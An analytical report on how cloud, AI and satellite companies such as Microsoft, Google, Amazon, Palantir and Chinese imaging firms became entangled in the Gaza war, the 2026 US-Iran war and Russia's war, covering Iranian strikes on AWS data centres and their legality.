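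Translation is the vendor service that could most directly cause a mistake. One intelligence officer told the Associated Press he had seen targeting errors based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but listening to the original call takes an extra step. OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper model, which transcribes and translates speech, sometimes produces text that nobody said. The officer's account does not identify the software involved, so it is not evidence against Whisper or Microsoft.

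The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reports that Unit 8200 has also used intercepted Palestinian communications to build its own tool similar to ChatGPT. According to the headline, reservists brought expertise from Google, Meta and Microsoft to the project. Skills gained at American companies could therefore contribute to a strike even when the companies' products did not, and the companies could not withdraw those skills as they could a service.

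### Microsoft's first review

In May 2025, three months after the Associated Press investigation, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. The company confirmed that it sold Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It said it had also given Israel limited emergency help finding hostages after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others.

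Microsoft added that militaries usually carry out surveillance and similar operations with their own software or that of defence contractors, and that it had not supplied any such software. This is consistent with what is known about the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel. But these systems can use information that passed through an American company's storage or translation service, and Microsoft did not address this in its statement.

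The company also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what happened on the Israeli government cloud that other companies ran. Its finding of "no evidence" was therefore weak, and within three months journalists found evidence that the review had missed.

### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a late 2021 meeting between Sariel and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with Unit 8200 to build a separate, customised area within Azure.

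Azure let the unit store the calls of millions of Palestinians, up from the tens of thousands it defined as suspects. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of other army units also bought Microsoft's services.

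Some sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Both accounts are plausible, because recordings of almost everybody's calls would contain real threats as well as material that officers could use against nearly anyone.

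Microsoft told the journalists that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about the surveillance of civilians. A spokesperson said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military first said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it added that it had never worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data. Microsoft's findings soon cast serious doubt on that denial.

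### The decision of 25 September 2025

On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Six weeks later, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found support for parts of The Guardian's reporting. He said it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for an unnamed unit of Israel's defence ministry.

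The reviewers used Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. Such records can show how much storage a customer rents, in which country, and which AI services it uses, but not whether a recording came from a militant or a civilian, or whether anyone later used it to plan a strike. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

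Microsoft could have learned more from its own staff. The leaked documents mention daily contact between its engineers and Unit 8200. An intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary knew the unit was running out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. This may explain why the first review found nothing in dozens of interviews.

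An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, which carries the agency's report, says that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee who organises protests with No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win", but said that most of the military's contract was still in place.

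The official was anonymous and had an obvious interest in making the decision look harmless, but the timing supports him. According to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. If the move happened as reported, Unit 8200 had begun to leave Microsoft more than a month before Microsoft closed the account.

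SpaceX's restriction on Russian troops in February 2026 was much more disruptive because the troops could not quickly find another satellite network. A cloud customer, by contrast, can copy its data to a competitor's servers, especially with several weeks' notice. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had followed the terms of service, which was fair to a customer but would also have given the ministry time to prepare.

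### What Microsoft still supplied in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. JNS cites a report that the company had put the Israeli branch under its French office during an internal investigation, and that several managers in its government division had also left. Davies and Abraham write that the investigation examined conflicts between employees' duties to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli military. Some employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

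On 4 June Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the September findings unchanged and sets out five improvements. The company will review national security contracts more carefully before signing them and check more often how its policies apply as circumstances change. It will give employees better guidance and another way to report concerns, and will look at how it manages security clearances outside the United States. This last measure could matter most, because an employee with a clearance from a foreign government may learn things they cannot legally tell headquarters.

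The summary confirms that Microsoft still provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud storage and AI, including translation. It does not repeat the May 2025 claim that there was no evidence of harm, or indicate whether the company still believes it. Microsoft's September decision concerned the surveillance of civilians, which broke its rules. The second inquiry did not publicly answer the separate question of whether Microsoft's services helped the military to kill people.

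IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* calls Microsoft's steps "extremely meaningful" but notes that outside journalism, rather than internal criticism, prompted them. Amnesty International also welcomed the decision and asked Microsoft to examine all its surveillance and AI contracts with Israel. In August 2026, a year after their encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, protesters repeated their demand that the company cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

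In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. He has asked the court to block the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors are using as evidence. Even if the restrictions did affect the recordings, this would not contradict the Israeli official, because a military can lose some of the records needed for a trial and still be able to carry out strikes.

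### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may not have been able to restrict Israel's use of their products as Microsoft did. In 2021 they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide Israel's government with cloud computing and AI. In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including what they described as a finalised version of the contract. According to their report, the contract forbids such restrictions even when Israel's use breaks the companies' terms of service, and a company that imposed them would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

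Israel must still follow its own law and respect copyright, and it may not resell the technology. The companies reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted its conditions. Israeli officials had worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might force a supplier to cut them off, so they prepared for this two years before the war.

The documents also describe a secret signal, known as the "winking mechanism", for cases where a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company would pay Israel a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If identifying the country would break the order, the company would pay 100,000 shekels instead. American lawyers told The Guardian that such payments could violate a company's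 duty to keep an order secret.

Google called it "absurd" to suggest that it was involved in illegal activity, and Amazon denied having any process for getting around confidentiality obligations. Israel's Finance Ministry rejected the suggestion that it made companies break the law. The ministry would not disclose the terms but said both companies had "stringent contractual obligations" that protected Israel's vital interests.

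Google also said that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract", according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025). The journalists say they saw the finished contract as well as the tender, which weakens this reply, but outsiders cannot settle the question without the published text. The Finance Ministry's statement fits the journalists' account fairly well, and neither company has publicly said that it is able to suspend Israel's service.

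The work that Nimbus covers is also disputed. In 2024 Google told The Intercept that the contract was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence, according to an excerpt from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But Israeli security sources told journalists for the 2025 investigation that the army had used Nimbus infrastructure extensively, including large data centres that Google and Amazon had built in Israel. "Not directed at" may mean only that Google did not design the service for such work. Google also gave the military access to advanced AI soon after the Hamas attack, according to internal documents obtained by The Washington Post and described in Ynet's *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza*.

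A more specific accusation came in February 2026. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a former employee's complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 someone using an Israeli military email address asked Google's support staff for help making its Gemini model more reliable at finding drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial footage. The sender's name matched that of an employee at CloudEx, which the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran tests, according to La Nación's *Medio Oriente*.

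Google denies that it broke its own rules. The complaint contains no direct proof that the footage came from Gaza, and a support request does not show that the software ever worked well enough to use. Still, the customer apparently specified in the request what it wanted Gemini to find. Google therefore had much better information about the intended use than a cloud company gets from a storage bill.

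Amazon has said the least in public. It told the journalists that it does not discuss customers without their consent and does not "have visibility into their workloads". The American digital rights group EFF wrote in 2026 that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus, while Google had repeatedly promised answers without taking meaningful action. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, Microsoft's decision sent the business to a company that reportedly had no contractual right to make the same decision.

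### Palantir's agreement with Israel

Much less is publicly known about Palantir's work in Israel than about its work in Ukraine. In January 2024 the company and Israel's defence ministry agreed on a "strategic partnership", which a Palantir executive told Bloomberg would support "war-related missions". Mednick and colleagues say the partnership provides AI systems for Israel's war efforts, but they do not identify the systems or the units that use them.

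Critics often connect Palantir to Lavender and Gospel because the company sells targeting software elsewhere. Palantir has denied involvement in either, and the dates partly support this because Unit 8200's AI chief said his tool was first used in 2021, three years before the partnership. Palantir's software could still combine intelligence for the officers who use those systems, as it does for American and Ukrainian officers, but no public document shows this.

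Palantir openly supports Israel's war, while Google and Microsoft have emphasised the limits on their involvement. An enemy of Israel would therefore need less evidence to accuse Palantir, even though the leaked documents reveal much more about Microsoft.

### Reactions outside the war

None of the armed groups fighting Israel is known to have attacked a cloud company because of these services. Hamas had little ability to attack an American company's property outside Israel. Yemen's Houthi movement had longer-range weapons and widened the war by attacking ships in the Red Sea. It justified those attacks by citing Israel's campaign in Gaza, the ships' supposed links to Israel and, later, American and British strikes on Yemen, and cloud contracts do not seem to have played a part.

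Iran is the main exception. In June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Israel, an Iranian missile landed near a technology park in Beersheba where Microsoft has offices. Israeli military technology units are based nearby, so the location alone does not show that Microsoft was the target. In 2026 Iran listed American technology companies as targets and attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf. By then it was also fighting the United States, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' work for Israel motivated these actions.

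The cloud services probably also mattered less to Israel's enemies because the United States openly supplies Israel with aircraft and bombs. Those weapons were already a much stronger reason to retaliate against the United States than cloud services such as translation, for anyone who wanted one.

According to the leaked documents and the intelligence sources, a data centre in the Netherlands, which was not fighting in Gaza, held recordings that helped Israel plan air strikes. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that such arrangements were legally risky, because French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services. It added that the Dutch were working on a similar law. After the investigation appeared, campaigners protested at one of Microsoft's European data centres, and investors pressed the company about its oversight of customers.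 The recordings had reportedly left the Netherlands before any court could order Microsoft to stop storing them.

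## Iran's attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. All three countries fought directly, so the war was not a proxy war, but it is a useful comparison for Ukraine and Gaza. Iran attacked an American company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, neither of which had joined the opening attack, citing the centres' supposed military role. Russia has struck data centres in Kyiv, but it has not bombed a vendor's property in a third country.

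### The strikes of 1 March

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A drone that struck nearby damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. AWS confirmed this the next day in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026).

The strikes in the UAE were probably deliberate. A data centre is a large target, and Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran's intent in Bahrain is less clear, because the drone may have narrowly missed the data centre or hit another intended target. The time of the attack is also uncertain. RUSI puts it before sunrise, but AWS's first notice, reported in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, gave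 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is late afternoon in Dubai.

AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can normally keep running if one fails. But the attack knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once, along with one in Bahrain, so this protection failed for many customers. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists three large Emirati banks, two payment platforms and the ride-hailing company Careem among those reporting outages. Some affected businesses had no real presence in the Middle East and did not know that their cloud services ran through it.

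### The company lists and the April attacks

On 11 March the Tasnim news agency, which is close to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, published a list of what it called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The list had 29 entries, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Some were offices. A software sales office is much harder to justify as a target than a data centre, because destroying it would rarely interrupt any military service.

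Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai* reports that on 31 March the Guards named 18 companies as targets and told their employees to "immediately leave their workplaces". Most of the companies were American, but they included G42, an Emirati AI company, so Iran was threatening the host country's own technology industry as well as its foreign suppliers. The warning might have saved lives, but it did not make civilian offices lawful targets.

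Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire and blamed "Iranian aggression". On 2 April the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre there in their "first action" against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). The Guards called the attack retaliation for assassinations of Iranians. Iran had already hit Amazon in March, so "first action" may mean the first in the campaign announced on 31 March.

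Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, but Amazon's later updates support the claim of serious damage. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the AWS region in Bahrain lost a second availability zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

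Two other Iranian claims have much less support. Ground News reports that the Guards said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which the UAE denied. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft said it had suffered no hits or outages. The UAE wants to look safe for investors and Microsoft wants to keep its customers, so both had reason to deny a hit, but a serious hit on a large cloud provider is difficult to hide. Amazon's customers reported outages on the day of the first attack, and no similar reports emerged about Oracle or Microsoft.

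### More strikes in July, and permanent losses

The United States and Iran agreed a truce in early April and in June announced a deal to end the war, but fighting resumed in July after President Trump declared the ceasefire "over". On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (Aaj News, 2026) notes that nobody could verify the claim that day.

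Bloomberg later checked European satellite images and found damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. ICT Business reports that the conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on Askar on 18 and 21 July and on Zallaq on 24 July. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs the Askar site, which hosts Amazon's equipment.

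Amazon's repair forecasts kept getting worse. In March it warned that recovery would be prolonged. On 30 April it said the UAE region needed several more months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). (CNN dates the initial attack to 30 April, probably confusing it with this update.) On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones, and promised its Bahraini customers more news in early 2027.

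Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Those with backups in the same country were most at risk. Abuwasel had warned of this risk in March, because Gulf governments require some public-sector data to stay within their borders, and contractors bidding for government work must often store theirs locally too. These rules, meant to keep data under national control, may have left some of it with no copy outside the war zone.

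Abuwasel also doubts that companies can make Iran pay. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed no compensation, partly because the company's contract required it to carry Spanish government messages. Courts in Dubai may also leave cloud companies to bear their customers' losses. In 2017 they ruled against an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight because of the war in Yemen, finding that military disruption there was foreseeable.

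### When an attacker may lawfully hit a data centre

In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt examine whether the sites qualified as military objectives, which requires that they contribute effectively to military action and that attacking them offer a definite military advantage. They leave aside the separate question of whether Iran had any right to use force against the UAE and Bahrain.

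They set a fairly low bar for effective contribution. A data centre meets it if it processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it only stores personnel records for civilian employees uninvolved in fighting, such as park rangers. The contribution must come from the particular site, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. In July the Guards justified another strike on the Bahrain site by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Even if this is true of the company, it does not show what the servers in Bahrain were doing.

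Whether an attack on a data centre offers a definite military advantage depends on the circumstances at the time. If the US military had trained a model there last year and now ran it elsewhere, bombing the building would not affect the model. If engineers were still updating the model there during the war, the attack could disrupt current operations and would be easier to justify.

Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so it is hard to see what military service Iran could still have interrupted with the July strikes. Iran might have wanted to stop Amazon from rebuilding, or it might have known of another user at the Askar site, but it would need evidence that the armed forces used the site or were going to.

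#### Backup sites

Cloud companies keep copies of data so that losing one building matters little, which seems to undermine any claim that destroying it offers a definite advantage. A Just Security article argues that destroying one copy still gives the attacker a smaller advantage, which must be weighed against civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, states that backups should not affect the assessment of definite advantage at all.

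The two positions are close in practice. Suppose a targeting program runs in three zones, and when one is attacked, the other two take over within a minute. Under both approaches, the building hit could still be a military objective. The benefit of Just Security's approach is that the attacker must then count only a minute's interruption as its gain when weighing it against the harm to a bank or hospital. UNIDIR does not discuss how backups affect that weighing.

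#### Doubt about military use

Iran's biggest legal problem is the rule that an attacker unsure whether an object is civilian must generally presume that it is. Iranian state television said the Guards had struck the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. The word "identify" may be a matter of translation, since The Intercept describes the aim as highlighting the role, but that would also require evidence that the centres had a military role.

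RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the sites. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each one's data is stored, and they can move work between buildings. This makes it very difficult for an attacker to obey the law, but it does not remove the presumption of civilian use. Otherwise, an attacker could lawfully bomb any data centre simply because it did not know who used it.

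#### Whether American military data was there

The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Nobody has shown that the military used AWS's sites in the Gulf.

There are good reasons to doubt that the Pentagon stored data in the Gulf data centres. Just Security explains that the Pentagon requires its cloud suppliers to keep data within the United States or on its own premises, unless an official authorises an exception. The Intercept reports that Microsoft's regions reserved for the Pentagon are in Iowa and Virginia, and that Oracle's are in Illinois, Arizona and Virginia. Amazon does not disclose the locations of its Pentagon regions.

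Any American use of the Gulf sites is somewhat more likely to have involved running AI than storing files. Just Security takes this view because an officer who needs a quick answer from an AI system benefits from having the computer nearby. However, this is an argument about what would be useful, and there is no public evidence that the sites were used this way.

Local storage rules could also have put some data belonging to the Emirati and Bahraini armed forces, or their contractors, in the buildings that Iran hit. Once Iran was at war with these countries, their military use would count as much as American use. But Iran based its public case on the United States, and there is no public evidence of Emirati or Bahraini military use either.

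In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the legal blog Opinio Juris, Moffet and Travers find no indication that the data centres had a current or planned role in military AI. UNIDIR and Just Security know of no public information that settles whether they did. Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Just Security says the strikes were unlawful if the centres had no present or almost certain future military use, but it gives no final verdict. UNIDIR does not judge the strikes.

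#### Civilians who share the building

Moffet and Travers also argue that an attack could be indiscriminate even if the military did use a data centre, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They cite the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, under which a cyberattack on a shared data centre can be indiscriminate if a more precise attack is possible. The analogy is imperfect, because an attacker with only missiles may not have a more precise option. Under the usual approach, the whole building becomes a military objective if part of it qualifies as one, and the attacker must then consider proportionality.

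Lawyers disagree about which harm to count at that stage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count damage to servers that only civilians use. The United States and Israel hold that the building is a single target, so the attacker need not count damage to its civilian parts. Iran could therefore defend its strikes most easily by using the legal view of the two countries it was fighting, if it could first show that the data centres had a military use.

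Under either view, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries, including indirect ones. If losing a data centre stopped a hospital from treating patients, the harm to patients would count. Being unable to open a banking app for a few days would not, unless it led to something worse, such as severe hunger. Most of the harm reported in March was similar to the banking example, so proportionality is a weaker objection to the strikes than the lack of evidence of military use.

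The same rules apply to attacks on data centres in Iran. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. They found too little information to judge those attacks, though they think such strikes risk being indiscriminate.

All three analyses say or suggest that armed forces should keep their data away from civilian data where they can. South Korea's military has its own data centre, and North Korea's attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained data centres that can be sent to remote places. Separation is expensive, and it would deprive armies of some of the computing power that makes commercial clouds attractive.

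### Whether the data centres brought the war to the Gulf

Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones at neighbouring countries on 28 February, the day before it hit two Amazon data centres. The data centres were a very small part of what Iran attacked. The UAE's defence ministry soon counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones aimed at the country (ABC News, 2026). Drones caused fires at several hotels in Dubai, and *The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin, 2026) describes attacks on American bases, oil facilities, airports, commercial ships and a desalination plant.

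Iran would almost certainly have attacked the UAE and Bahrain even if Amazon had never built anything in the Gulf, because both countries host American forces and Iran was trying to make the war damaging for US partners. The July strikes fit this pattern. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026) describes footage of missiles launched at Jordan and Gulf states on the day of the first recorded strike on Askar.

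Amazon's work for armies may still explain why Iran chose these data centres. RUSI suggests three motives: to scare off foreign investment, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war. Only the second depends on that work, since a hotel fire would serve the other two just as well.

Iran's repeated attacks on Amazon are the best evidence that Iran cared which company it hit. By July, a strike in Bahrain could cause few new outages for Amazon's customers, because Amazon's cloud region there was already offline. Iran may have wanted to punish a Pentagon supplier or just to hit a famous American company again. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that to Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract with Amazon, yet only Amazon has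 confirmed damage from these attacks. A military contract was therefore not enough to get a company bombed, and the location of its buildings may have mattered more.

Iran's stated reasons also changed. In March it cited the centres' role in military and intelligence work, in April revenge for assassinations, and in July Amazon's services to American intelligence. These reasons are compatible, but they seem more like justifications for attacking a convenient American target than findings from an investigation into how the US military used the centres.

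The attacks affected the Gulf's plans for AI. The UAE is revising its project for a 5-gigawatt AI data centre, one of the largest outside the United States, according to six people cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus of about ten square miles near Abu Dhabi. Insurance for data centres has also become more expensive, and some insurers refuse to cover certain risks. If Iran aimed to make hosting American technology more expensive, it had some success, though it did not prove that any of the buildings had a military use.

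### Neutrality in public and air strikes in secret

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait said they were not parties to the war. The UAE promised not to let anyone use its airspace, territory or waters for attacks on Iran, and not to provide logistical support. Saudi Arabia had told Iran much the same a month before the war, and Kuwait made a similar statement.

Kudrin doubts that a state with permanent American bases can keep a promise to stay out of a war. The troops, command systems and supplies are already there when a war begins, and the host has little practical control over their use. An American-run data centre poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Emirati government could promise to stay out of the war without knowing whether a server in Dubai was processing American intelligence. UNIDIR warns that armies' use of foreign data centres could tempt an attacker to strike neutral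 countries far from the fighting.

The UAE reportedly abandoned its neutrality during the war. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that the country had secretly bombed Iran, including a refinery on Lavan Island in early April. JNS's *UAE pounded Iran with dozens of airstrikes during war* summarises a later Journal report of dozens of air strikes, coordinated with Washington and Jerusalem, that began in the first days of the war and ended the day after the April ceasefire announcement. Saudi Arabia also carried out numerous strikes in late March, according to Reuters sources cited in France 24's *Why did Saudi Arabia and the UAE allegedly carry out secret bombing* (2026).

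The UAE has not publicly acknowledged its strikes on Iran, and the accounts of them rely on unnamed officials, but those accounts are consistent with its other actions. Israel sent the UAE an Iron Dome air-defence battery and several dozen soldiers to operate it, Israeli officials told Axios for *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026). The UAE also backed UN resolutions authorising force to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, closed institutions in Dubai with links to Iran and restricted visas for Iranians, according to investingLive's *UAE carried out covert strikes on Iran as Gulf war escalated* (2026).

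Iran's bombardment had already made the neutrality claims doubtful. Just Security treats the attacks on the UAE and Bahrain as the start of an armed conflict between Iran and each of them, whatever the two governments said. Kudrin stresses that a neutral state may defend itself without giving up its neutrality. Shooting down drones clearly counts as self-defence, but bombing an Iranian refinery is much harder to present as repelling an attack.

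There is little sign that the attacks on Amazon pushed the UAE into the war. H. A. Hellyer, a RUSI analyst quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026), says Abu Dhabi's outlook changed dramatically after the first Iranian strikes on the country, which began on 28 February and hit far more than data centres. The government may have been especially angry about the damage to an industry it had invested heavily in, but no official is known to have named the data centres as a reason to fight.

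*Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) reports that by June the war had badly shaken the Gulf states' confidence in American protection. On 12 November the Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported relief in the region after Trump said that months of military operations against Iran had ended. But *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reports that he ruled out a deal with Iran in early December. Amazon was therefore repairing its remaining sites in the UAE without a settlement that would protect them.

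## Suppliers on the other side: Chinese satellite firms and American chips in Russian drones

American officials say that Chinese companies gave Iran satellite images of US bases while Iran was firing missiles at them. Washington has made similar accusations since 2023 about images of Ukraine and the Red Sea. The United States is in roughly the same position as Russia is with Starlink and Palantir, because its enemy is getting useful services from companies in a powerful country that says it is not at war. American computing modules also keep turning up in Russian drones, although in this case the supplier's government has banned the sale.

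### Spacety and the Wagner Group

Spacety, a Changsha company founded in 2016 by former employees of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes small radar imaging satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, which is useful for imaging Ukraine in winter. According to SpaceNews, the company had launched only two of these satellites by early 2023, so it probably could not photograph the same place often. Its images would therefore have been more useful for finding trenches and depots than for following vehicles.

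On 26 January 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Chinese satellite company Spacety and its Luxembourg subsidiary. It accused them of supplying a Russian technology company with images of Ukraine to help the Wagner Group, the mercenary force then fighting for Bakhmut. The Treasury did not publish the orders or the images. Spacety denied helping Russia and said it had cut no deals there since international sanctions began, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese satellite start-up named in US sanctions aimed at Wagner group*. One of the two accounts is probably wrong, because even if a middleman hid Wagner's involvement from Spacety, the company denied any dealings with Russia at all.

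According to Bloomberg's *US Targets Chinese Company in Broader Russia Sanctions Push*, there was no indication that the Chinese government knew what the company was doing. AFP's *US targets Chinese firm for helping Russian group in Ukraine* (2023) reports that some members of Congress nonetheless wanted stronger action against Beijing, but the administration punished only the company.

### Chang Guang, from Wagner to the Houthis

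Chang Guang Satellite Technology is a much bigger supplier. It runs Jilin-1, a constellation of more than a hundred satellites. The government of Jilin province helped found the company, which makes it harder for Beijing to deny ties to it.

The US State Department first sanctioned Chang Guang in December 2023, under an order aimed at Russia. Two months earlier, French reporters had published details of a contract in which Wagner bought the use of two Chang Guang satellites, and images from them, through a Beijing intermediary for about $30 million. The contract is better evidence than the Treasury offered against Spacety because it has a date, a price and named satellites.

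In April 2025 the State Department's spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, said that Chang Guang was "directly supporting" Houthi attacks on US interests, according to Malay Mail's *Washington slams China-based satellite firm for ‘unacceptable’ support to Iran-backed Houthis* (2025). She was confirming a Financial Times report that the company had supplied images for targeting American warships and other vessels in the Red Sea. *Legal Vigilance Update 28* (2025), a legal note from INDOPACOM, the American military command for the Pacific, repeats the accusation but cites only Bruce's briefing and the newspaper, so it adds no independent evidence.

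American officials also did not say publicly how quickly the Houthis received any images. A ship travelling at 15 knots moves about 28 kilometres in an hour, so a satellite image helps an attacker hit it only if the image arrives very quickly or the attacker can track the ship another way. Chang Guang denied having any business with the Houthis or Iran.

Bruce did partly blame the Chinese state. She said Beijing's support for the company contradicted its claims to support peace, and that China had rejected repeated American appeals to stop the supply (The Washington Times, 2025). Fortune reports that her accusation came as American aircraft bombed the Houthi-held fuel port at Ras Isa, in the deadliest strike of that campaign. The United States was killing people on the side allegedly being supplied, while it criticized the supplier in press briefings.

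### Three companies and the war with Iran

On 8 May 2026 the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies over the war with Iran, which the American military calls Operation Epic Fury. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) for that day accuses each of something different:

- Chang Guang collected images of American and allied military sites to meet Iranian requests.
- The Earth Eye provided images to Iran. Defence Matters mentions earlier reporting that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had obtained access to a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, which would have let them watch American bases more closely.
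- MizarVision, whose legal name is Meentropy Technology, published "open-source images" that showed American military activity.

MizarVision is the only one of the three whose main product is analysis. A picture of an air base is of limited use until somebody identifies what is on it, and IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that AI identified fighter jets, fuel depots and radars. The company also claimed to have tracked American B-2 bombers, according to EurAsian Times. Such analysis would have saved Iranian analysts time even if nobody in Tehran ever contacted the company.

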